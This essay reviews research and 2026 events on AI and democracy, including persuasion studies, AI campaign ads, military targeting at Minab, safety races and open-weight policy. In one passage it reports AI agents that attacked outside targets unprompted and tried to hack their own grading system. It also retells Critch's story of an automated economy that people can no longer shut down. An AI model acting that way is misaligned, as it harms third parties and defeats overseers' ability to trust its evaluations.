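Participants in these experiments had agreed to a long conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

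Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

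That seems right for users who mostly want help with recipes and spreadsheets. But an effect of one percentage point wouldn't be negligible if a company with hundreds of millions of users pushed them all in the same direction. The experiment pushed each person away from their starting view, so it doesn't show what a one-sided campaign would do. It also covered only one policy.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. More of the effect on opinions can last over shorter periods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that 57% of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks in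 an experiment on immigration policy that began with 5,198 people. A campaign that reached voters in October could therefore expect some benefit in November, but one that reached them in spring would probably have to reach them again.

Conversation is also only one form of influence, and the chat experiments provide very little evidence about the others. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also counts capturing attention, building relationships and making some topics unpleasant to think about as persuasion. Linch thinks it is surprisingly hard to know how good AI is at persuasion in this broad sense, but that it probably doesn't yet beat professionals in the real world.

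### What happened in the midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI-made advertising on a large scale. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. By mid-October the count was 220, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Campaigns spent at least $187 million promoting such ads, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The ratio is so high partly because the 2024 total was only about $60,000. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

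Viewers often had no way of knowing that a campaign video was made with AI. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

Undisclosed AI use isn't necessarily deceptive. Some campaigns used AI images where they would once have bought stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The fabricated monologue is clearly manipulation, but a synthetic picture of a wheat field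 usually isn't. The spending total includes both kinds of use, so it measures how widely campaigns used AI but is a poor measure of how much they deceived anyone.

There is no good evidence that any of this changed the results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it didn't. Campaigns acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective. If the ads had won over voters late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

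This makes a large late swing towards the Republicans unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and they would already have reflected any opinions the ads changed in September. Much of the $187 million may have replaced ordinary advertising, in which case AI made the ads cheaper to produce without making them better. Most of the money paid for ads that people watch, whereas AI's advantage in the laboratory came from conversation.

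Comparisons between AI and advertising can be uneven. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. But in one of its experiments, the chatbot had up to 500 seconds, while the video it was compared with lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

Some campaigns also used chatbots to hear from more voters by text message, and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

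The low response rate limits how many minds a campaign can change by text. If it texts a million voters, about 17,000 reply. If every one of those conversations worked as well as the open one in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the campaign would change about 3,600 minds on one policy, or 0.36% of the people it texted. Some elections are decided by smaller margins, but this rough estimate is generous, since changing someone's view of a policy is much easier than changing their vote, and the other side can send texts too.

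In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that the AI election manipulation many people had predicted had not materialised. In one attempt, recounted by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024, before the presidential primary, and urged them to "save their vote" for November. After the 2026 midterms, still nobody has shown that AI changed an election result, but the remark no longer describes what campaigns do. Undisclosed AI advertising is now routine, and some of it is manipulative by any definition.

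### How governments hear citizens

Elections show governments every few years which candidates people prefer, but very little about why. To learn more, governments rely on letters, public consultations, petitions, court cases and protests. These channels are more exposed to AI than the ballot is, even though they get much less attention. The law limits each citizen to one vote per contest, whereas letters were scarce only because they took effort to write, and AI has removed most of that effort.

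Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop with three stages. At the input stage, citizens send demands and information to institutions through voting and other means. At the processing stage, institutions weigh this input and decide. At the feedback stage, they tell the public what they decided and why, clearly enough for people to object or ask for something different next time. The loop works only while the stages stay connected. A ministry could hold a well-attended consultation and write an excellent policy, yet still fail its citizens if the consultation did not influence the policy.

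The paper sets out seven ways in which AI could break the loop. One of them, "congested bureaucracy", is mostly a problem of volume. If an agency's staff can read 500 letters a day, 20,000 letters will take them 40 working days, but 400,000 will take more than three years. The agency will have to read a sample or have AI summarise the letters. A sample is enough to estimate how many people support or oppose a proposal. But a consultation is also meant to find the one letter from a nurse or a bridge inspector who has noticed that the draft rule won't work, and a 5% sample will miss that letter 19 times out of 20. An AI summary might include it or might leave it out as untypical.

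"Belief homogenisation" affects public input at the drafting stage. If most people draft their views with help from a few similarly trained models, the range of ideas they express in public narrows. Officials could then mistake similarities produced by the models for public consensus. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that the methods developers use to make models safe and helpful contribute to this narrowing, so improving alignment with those methods might not fix it. Congestion doesn't depend on alignment, because officials would still have to process a million letters even if every one were polite, accurate and sincere.

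The problem at the feedback stage is "unauditable authority". When an AI system helps decide who gets a benefit or a permit, its reasoning may be opaque, it may make too many decisions for anyone to review, and outsiders may have no access to it. Together these can overwhelm existing oversight. Someone refused without a usable reason doesn't know what to appeal against or which politician to blame. This also harms the next round of input, because people can't complain about a rule they can't identify.

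Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues believe that all seven failures are already visible to some degree. How much they have changed what governments do is less clear. The old channels have long favoured well-organised groups with money, whereas a tenant who struggles with formal English can now, with AI's help, send a letter as clear as a property company's. Whether AI makes governments understand the public better or worse probably depends on how quickly they stop treating volume and polish as signs of public feeling, and some may manage that fairly easily.

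### Which kind of erosion, and how to measure it

Narayanan and Kapoor don't define democratic backsliding. Political scientists usually use the term for elected leaders who weaken the courts, the press or the electoral rules that constrain them. This definition fits the essay well, since someone who already wants to undermine democracy could use AI for surveillance or propaganda. But Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about social trust and the quality of public information, which can decline even if no one is trying to undermine democracy.

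Kulveit and colleagues describe a different kind of erosion, in which elections could stay free and the count honest while the results mattered less and less to a state that no longer depended on its citizens' labour. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see their work as adding institutional detail to this account, but their mechanisms don't require AI to replace human labour fully, only to change how hard it is to take part in government and to oversee it. Someone who accepts everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about the future of work therefore still has reason to worry about the loop. The two schools disagree about whether the loop could recover, as they do about other damaged institutions.

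The persuasion experiments don't measure either kind of erosion very well. They show whether AI can change people's minds, which is not in itself a sign that a democracy is failing. Campaigns could better test AI's effect on votes by randomly choosing which districts get AI canvassing and then comparing official results. For backsliding in the political scientists' sense, the useful evidence is whether leaders ignore court rulings, prosecute journalists or rewrite election rules, and whether AI made any of this easier.

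Measuring damage to the loop requires other methods. Researchers could take an old consultation in which experts agree on the important points, mix the original letters with many more AI-written ones, and count how many of those points officials still find. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of simulation. Agencies could also publish how often people appeal against automated decisions, how often they win, and how many refusals include a reason that someone could contest.

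The most telling measure would be whether policy still follows public opinion where officials rely heavily on AI. If it stops doing so mainly where leaders have also attacked the courts and the press, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI amplifies existing instabilities. If it stops even where elections remain competitive and leaders have not attacked these institutions, the structural explanation would look stronger. Researchers would need to measure the link between opinion and policy now, before most agencies depend on AI, because it was weak and unequal in many democracies long before chatbots arrived.

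## Competition: company safety races and military targeting

Keeping people involved in decisions and recording how AI affects them takes time and money, and a rival may do neither. Both schools accept that competition can therefore put careful actors at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an old problem with a known remedy, regulation. Structural-risk theorists worry most about contests that nobody can regulate, and war is the clearest example.

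### Who pays for an accident

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI arms race as competing companies, governments or armed forces deploying increasingly powerful AI without enough oversight or control. They worry more about races to deploy AI than races to invent it, because they think the harm comes mostly from use.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies race to cut safety when other people bear the cost of their accidents. Customers can rarely tell how safe a product is, and workers can rarely tell how safe a factory is, so a company that skimps on safety saves money without losing much business. Its careful rivals must then skimp too or compete at a disadvantage. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early airlines all went through such races. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the race ends once regulation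 makes companies bear the costs themselves, whether through inspections, liability for damage or honest labelling.

A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Cutting corners pays a company when

$$c + a > sH$$

Here $c$ is the money the company saves on safety, and $a$ is the business it wins from careful rivals or avoids losing to careless ones. $H$ is the expected harm, and $s$ is the share of that harm the company has to pay for. With invented values of 4 for $c$, 6 for $a$ and 50 for $H$, cutting corners pays whenever the company bears less than 20% of the harm. If two rivals both cut corners, neither gains customers, and each saves 4 by causing an expected harm of 50. If a regulator raises $s$ above 20%, the race ends without either company having to trust the other.

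Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. It had lost its licence and was about to shut down when the essay appeared in April 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, and critics often accused it of using its customers as test drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause the failures at Cruise and Uber. Regulation was light and came from several agencies, but any company could lose its licence.

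Later events in 2025 complicated the comparison. In June, Tesla started a small paid robotaxi service in Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat. In August, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash that involved its Autopilot software. Tesla's approach had therefore been expensive but had not driven it out of the market. Four companies are also a small sample, and Waymo could afford to be patient partly because Google's parent company funded it.

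Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the same Uber unit to argue nearly the opposite, that competition made a product more dangerous. Both accounts are right, because Uber did suffer for its carelessness, but only after someone had died. Markets and regulators can push an industry to improve after accidents like this because each one is small and easy to see, and the industry survives it. That would not work after an accident too large to recover from.

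Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a good counterexample. TikTok's success pushed other social media companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators did much to restrain them. One reason is that social harm is hard to trace to a product, which keeps $s$ close to zero however large $H$ is. Another is that expectations about safety take time to develop. Societies have had more than a century to form them for transport, and in the early decades of the car hardly anyone thought safety was the manufacturer's job.

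The essay predicts that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media, and it recommends gathering evidence early. This is sensible, but it implies that the remedy depends on someone being able to trace the harm. A chatbot that slowly isolates its users will be much harder to regulate than a car that hits a pedestrian.

### Why countries might not race

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to governments. They see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race each other into careless deployment because, unlike a company, a country can't push most of the harm from its accidents onto others. If it lets its hospitals use badly tested AI, for example, the victims are mostly its own patients.

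Narayanan and Kapoor note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power. The public in many countries turned against nuclear power because the danger was local, and this backlash probably held the industry back. They also point out that American state legislatures introduced 700 AI bills in 2024 alone, despite the talk of a race with China. They accept that a government in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this. The United States and China were competing to develop models, and neither was rushing to adopt AI haphazardly.

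The argument is persuasive for hospitals, but it depends on the assumption that developing AI is fairly harmless until someone deploys it. That assumption looks weaker after 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The economic damage was minimal, but some of it fell on organisations that weren't customers of the careless developer. An agent that can break into another organisation's computers at home can presumably do the same abroad.

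The essay also leaves out military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it is a concern, but say that its classified capabilities and unique dynamics need a deeper analysis. The exclusion is reasonable in an essay that already covers a lot, but it removes the case that fits their reasoning worst. When an army chooses targets carelessly, the people it kills by mistake are usually foreigners, so $s$ is low, and the advantage $a$ may be victory.

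### Outcomes that nobody wants

International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation where one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbours feel less safe. The neighbours arm in response, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. This can happen even when no government is aggressive, because governments can't be sure of one another's intentions and no higher authority can enforce their promises. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario of AI that tracks hidden missiles is an example, because a country might develop the technology for defence and still frighten its rivals into striking early.

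The AI researcher Andrew Critch extends this sort of reasoning to companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). It tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. In the best-known story, companies adopt AI tools that recommend more profitable decisions, and the most fully automated companies negotiate and produce faster than the rest. They increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. By the time people realise that the web isn't working in their interest, it is too widespread, too well defended and too bound up with their basic needs to shut down. It gradually uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

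Critch argues that some processes barely depend on who carries them out. He calls these "robust agent-agnostic processes" and gives wars and economies as the obvious examples. If one company in the web decided to slow down, another would take its business and the web would carry on much as before. The idea is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause, which is whether the risk would stay the same if any one person behaved differently.

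In Critch's story, companies could use up the drinking water even if every company's AI did what its shareholders wanted and the shareholders wanted to live. Each owner controls only one company, so a shareholder who tells a company to leave the water alone only leaves it for a competitor to use. Fisheries and pollution present the same problem, and governments sometimes solve it by passing a law that binds everyone. Critch's story therefore depends on governments being too slow, too weak or too busy competing with one another to pass such a law. The story is quite convincing about what unsupervised markets might do, but it tells us much less about how likely governments are to leave them unsupervised.

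### AI targeting in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides evidence about military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor set aside. The American military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

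Striking a thousand targets a day means striking one every 86 seconds. The decisions may have been slower, since planners can choose fixed targets long in advance, but somebody still has to confirm that each file is up to date. If that took two hours per target, the first day's list would have needed 250 people working eight-hour shifts. Even one error per thousand targets would have produced about 13 mistakes in the month.

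On the first morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Iranian state media said the strike killed 168 children and 14 teachers, while a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials and leaks:

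- The Los Angeles Times, as The Decoder relates, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems didn't share data with one another.
- CNN's sources said that staff ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own targeting software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
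- Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises its findings.
- In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a different account. Its argument was that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the naval compound in Minab was a fixed site already on file.

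These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That weakness probably had little to do with Minab, where the building was easy to see but the record of its use was wrong. AI may have contributed mainly by making it possible to work through old records faster than people could check them.

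The companies have said little. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's language model Claude was reportedly part of the Maven system at the time of the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June). David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a human made the final decision.

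Investigators sent their findings to the responsible military command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon still hadn't published them by late November. It is therefore not established whether Maven recommended the school, as Bloomberg reported, what a human reviewer saw, or how long the review took. Petraeus's belief that a human made the final decision doesn't answer these questions, because it would be true even if that person approved the target in a few seconds.

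### A race, poor oversight or both?

Nearly every failure reported at Minab was a failure of oversight. Michigan Public (2026) reported that before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians. Staff also didn't act on warnings. A well-run organisation could have avoided striking the school without slowing down much, since a list of Iranian businesses was enough to reveal it.

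There is less evidence of a race. In an arms race, a rival's carelessness forces you to be careless too, and nobody has suggested that Iran was using AI to choose targets so quickly that American planners had to rush to keep up. Much of the hurry seems to have been the Pentagon's own choice. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory, and the war was still going on nine months later.

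Even so, the strike passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause very well. One analyst did behave differently, by recording that the site had changed, but this didn't affect the outcome. The incentives consistently favored striking more targets, because planners could present the strikes as results and the people harmed by mistakes were in Iran. Minab is therefore good evidence for structural risk in the broad sense, but weak evidence for an arms race.

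The response to the strike looks more like a race. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the American command tightened its procedures afterwards and also expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, which is thinly sourced, adds that the Pentagon went ahead with a plan to make every branch of the military adopt Maven by September 2026, and that officials saw Maven's speed as a strategic necessity. More checking by AI may well prevent another strike like the one at Minab, but it also makes it harder for any commander to go back to a slower method.

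An AI supplier can't do much to hold an army back, because the army can buy elsewhere. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the American government said in court it had used Grok, from Elon Musk's company, for strikes on Iran. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude, the Pentagon would have had at least one other model to use.

A second episode fits the security dilemma better than Minab does. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) relays a report that an American intelligence analysis nearly led to war because its human author had relied on false claims from an AI model. If the report is accurate, an ordinary chatbot error became dangerous because two nuclear powers already distrusted each other. This is a single report about secret events, so it deserves some caution.

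### Can companies slow down on their own?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies described their companies' position in much the same terms as structural-risk theorists. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development deliberately.

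Anthropic then tested how much one company could do alone. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It did this to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

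Amodei believes a company can start a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those employers almost always become more interested in those practices. Reuters reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that caution always puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

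The six-week delay seems to have very little effect on the pace of AI, since delaying one pretraining run doesn't stop the rest of the company's research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated the effect with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

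Waiting periods do more, because they slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The last column shows the estimated effect on superintelligence, which Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated with the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The other two columns are Lifland's estimates.

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
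|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These figures assume that developers apply the wait throughout the period when AI research is speeding up. The delays stay modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but all the delays in the table are much shorter than that.

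The AI Futures Project expects a sudden takeoff, and its model assumes the kind of feedback that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt will matter so much. They also think a delay in training has little effect on society, because diffusion is slow. Whichever forecast is right, the episode is informative about competition, because a leading company whose chief executive is publicly worried has judged that it can spare weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

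Outsiders can't easily tell whether it spared even those. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered if Anthropic had finished training one set of models and was moving on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as employees, could answer such questions, and Anthropic has begun working with them.

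Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is unpersuaded by Amodei's comparison with supervisors inside banks. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas the people a company invites in can impose none. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples support it. Cruise, for instance, slowed down because it lost its licence, not because someone was watching.

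### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If one company can't safely slow down alone, the natural solution is for all of them to slow down together. Amodei called for this on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow their progress, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

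The suit is awkward because antitrust law permits one company to restrain itself, which competition makes difficult, but may forbid the joint restraint that would be easier to sustain. There is still good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. A cartel of the largest sellers might also agree to improve its products more slowly, and customers would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason or an excuse. The court had not settled whether the public statements amounted to an agreement at all.

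Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies needn't wait for one. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. Almost everyone in the dispute therefore agrees that the government could legitimately slow the companies down. But President Trump had just rejected calls for regulation when Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) appeared.

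### Who could change the incentives?

The disagreement between the two schools depends mainly on whether an authority is able and willing to penalize careless actors. This varies from one competition to another.

| Contest | Who could change the incentives | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Licensing agencies and courts | They can take cars off the road and award damages |
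| Social media feeds | National regulators | They can act, but struggle to show which product caused which harm |
| American AI companies | Congress and the president | The companies are asking for rules, and a White House accord favours embedded evaluators, but no law limits the pace |
| Military targeting | Each country's legislature and defence ministry | The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection office and hasn't published its findings on Minab |
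| Rival great powers | Only the powers themselves, by agreement | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong in the first row and weaker in later rows. In the fourth row an authority exists, but the government that wants faster strikes also controls the office meant to check them. In the last row there is nobody to raise $s$, which is the situation structural-risk theorists have in mind.

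Rival states can agree to restraint without a world government. American and Soviet leaders agreed to deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals while they still distrusted each other, because each could count the other's missiles. Nobody can count AI models from a satellite, so a similar agreement on AI would need inspectors inside data centres, or something equally intrusive. Narayanan and Kapoor say that international cooperation must play an important role, but they don't explain how rivals would verify it.

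Congress could provide some evidence fairly soon. If it restored the civilian-protection office and forced the Pentagon to publish the Minab review while the war continues, that would show that voters and legislators can still change a military's incentives under pressure. A binding limit on how fast American companies develop AI, passed while Chinese developers are less than a year behind, would be even stronger evidence for the normal-technology view. If Congress does neither, even though the companies' own employees have asked for help in slowing down, the structural account of competition will be much harder to dismiss.

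## Concentration of power: restrict powerful models or spread them

Any government able to hold back the AI companies would gain a lot of power over AI. Both schools fear that concentration of power, but they agree much less on whether it is safer to keep the most powerful models in a few hands or to let them spread.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download the published weights, run the model privately and remove its safeguards.

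### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies include export controls on chips, licences for building powerful models and bans on open weights. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these policies would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if AI were going to become superintelligent, because a government can monitor a handful of developers. They think the same policies do more harm than good if AI is a normal technology.

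*AI as Normal Technology* argues that restrictions on powerful models would probably be unenforceable. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a large state can easily afford to train a leading model. Criminals can ignore a licensing requirement. Inspectors could watch the biggest data centres, but as training gets cheaper they would have to watch smaller and smaller ones, under increasingly harsh laws. Smugglers already get around chip controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. This is evidence of weak enforcement, but imperfect controls can still slow a rival down.

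Restriction also creates single points of failure. When many products rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many Windows machines. The policy is itself a single point of failure, because it protects people only until someone leaks the weights or a hostile state trains its own model. By then, governments may have neglected defences closer to the harm, such as email filters or checks on who orders dangerous biological materials.

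Restricting powerful models concentrates the market because the aim is to have fewer developers. The remaining companies face less competition, and only their own researchers get the deep access to leading models that good safety research requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe nonproliferation as a mindset in which people put control of AI at the highest level they can, with governments and developers rather than the organisations and individuals who use it. A developer with this mindset might let its chatbot read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. This gives the chatbot more personal data and more discretion. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to safety is to withhold that kind of power from AI systems, so they think such measures increase the risk they are meant to reduce.

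### Four groups of resilience measures

Their alternative is resilience, which they divide into four groups. The last column of the table adds who would mainly have to act.

| Group | Examples | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | Support for the free press and fair labour markets | Legislatures and courts |
| Preparing for defence and good policy | Research on AI risks, transparency from developers, technical experts in government, public understanding of AI | Legislatures, agencies and developers |
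| Defences that help whatever AI becomes | Early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, help for defenders to adopt AI | Agencies, software companies and infrastructure operators |
| Defences that help if AI is normal | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Developers, competition authorities and legislatures |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they would be useful even if the normal-technology view were wrong. The fourth group, which includes open models, is a bet that the view is right. Open models let small companies, universities and defenders use and study powerful AI without anyone's permission, but they would make a superintelligence harder to control. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue this group cautiously and be ready to change course.

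A government that allows open release and later changes its mind can block new models, but it cannot recall weights that have already been published. This matters little while each open model soon becomes outdated. It would matter a great deal if a model were the first to make a catastrophe easy, because that model would stay just as dangerous after better ones appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are at least harmless if the assumptions behind them prove false. Neither the fourth group of policies nor nonproliferation clearly passes that test. To choose between them, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This favors allowing open models, because a ban would restrict freedom on such a basis. The argument is attractive, but it assumes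 that people harmed by a misused model have no comparable claim on the state's protection.

### Thompson's objection and the reply

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls the normal-technology essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has read about AI, and finds that growth and employment so far fit it well. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about danger. He thinks AI is abnormal because it gains risky abilities that even its developers didn't foresee, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling some products.

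Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They first clarify that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and economic growth. Slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker needn't retrain staff or reorganise a company before causing harm. The risk of misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

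Thompson doesn't define an extraordinary intervention, so they do. An intervention is more extraordinary the more of these marks it has:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has already happened.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose tool a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

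One mark can be enough, and each additional mark requires a stronger justification. Of the measures on the scale, Kapoor and Narayanan object mainly to the system that would be needed to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation altogether, which would have to cover open weights and even paid online access to capable models. They consider voluntary testing before a model's release fairly mild, and potentially useful if it gives defenders time to prepare. They also call export controls on chips a modest measure.

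"AI as Normal Technology" compares restricting powerful models with nuclear nonproliferation, which took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even that was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so the paper expects controls on AI to erode constantly and governments to respond with harsher ones. It asks supporters of intervention where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict where AI researchers may travel.

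Their precedents include earlier American attempts to restrict information and software. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The eventual law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

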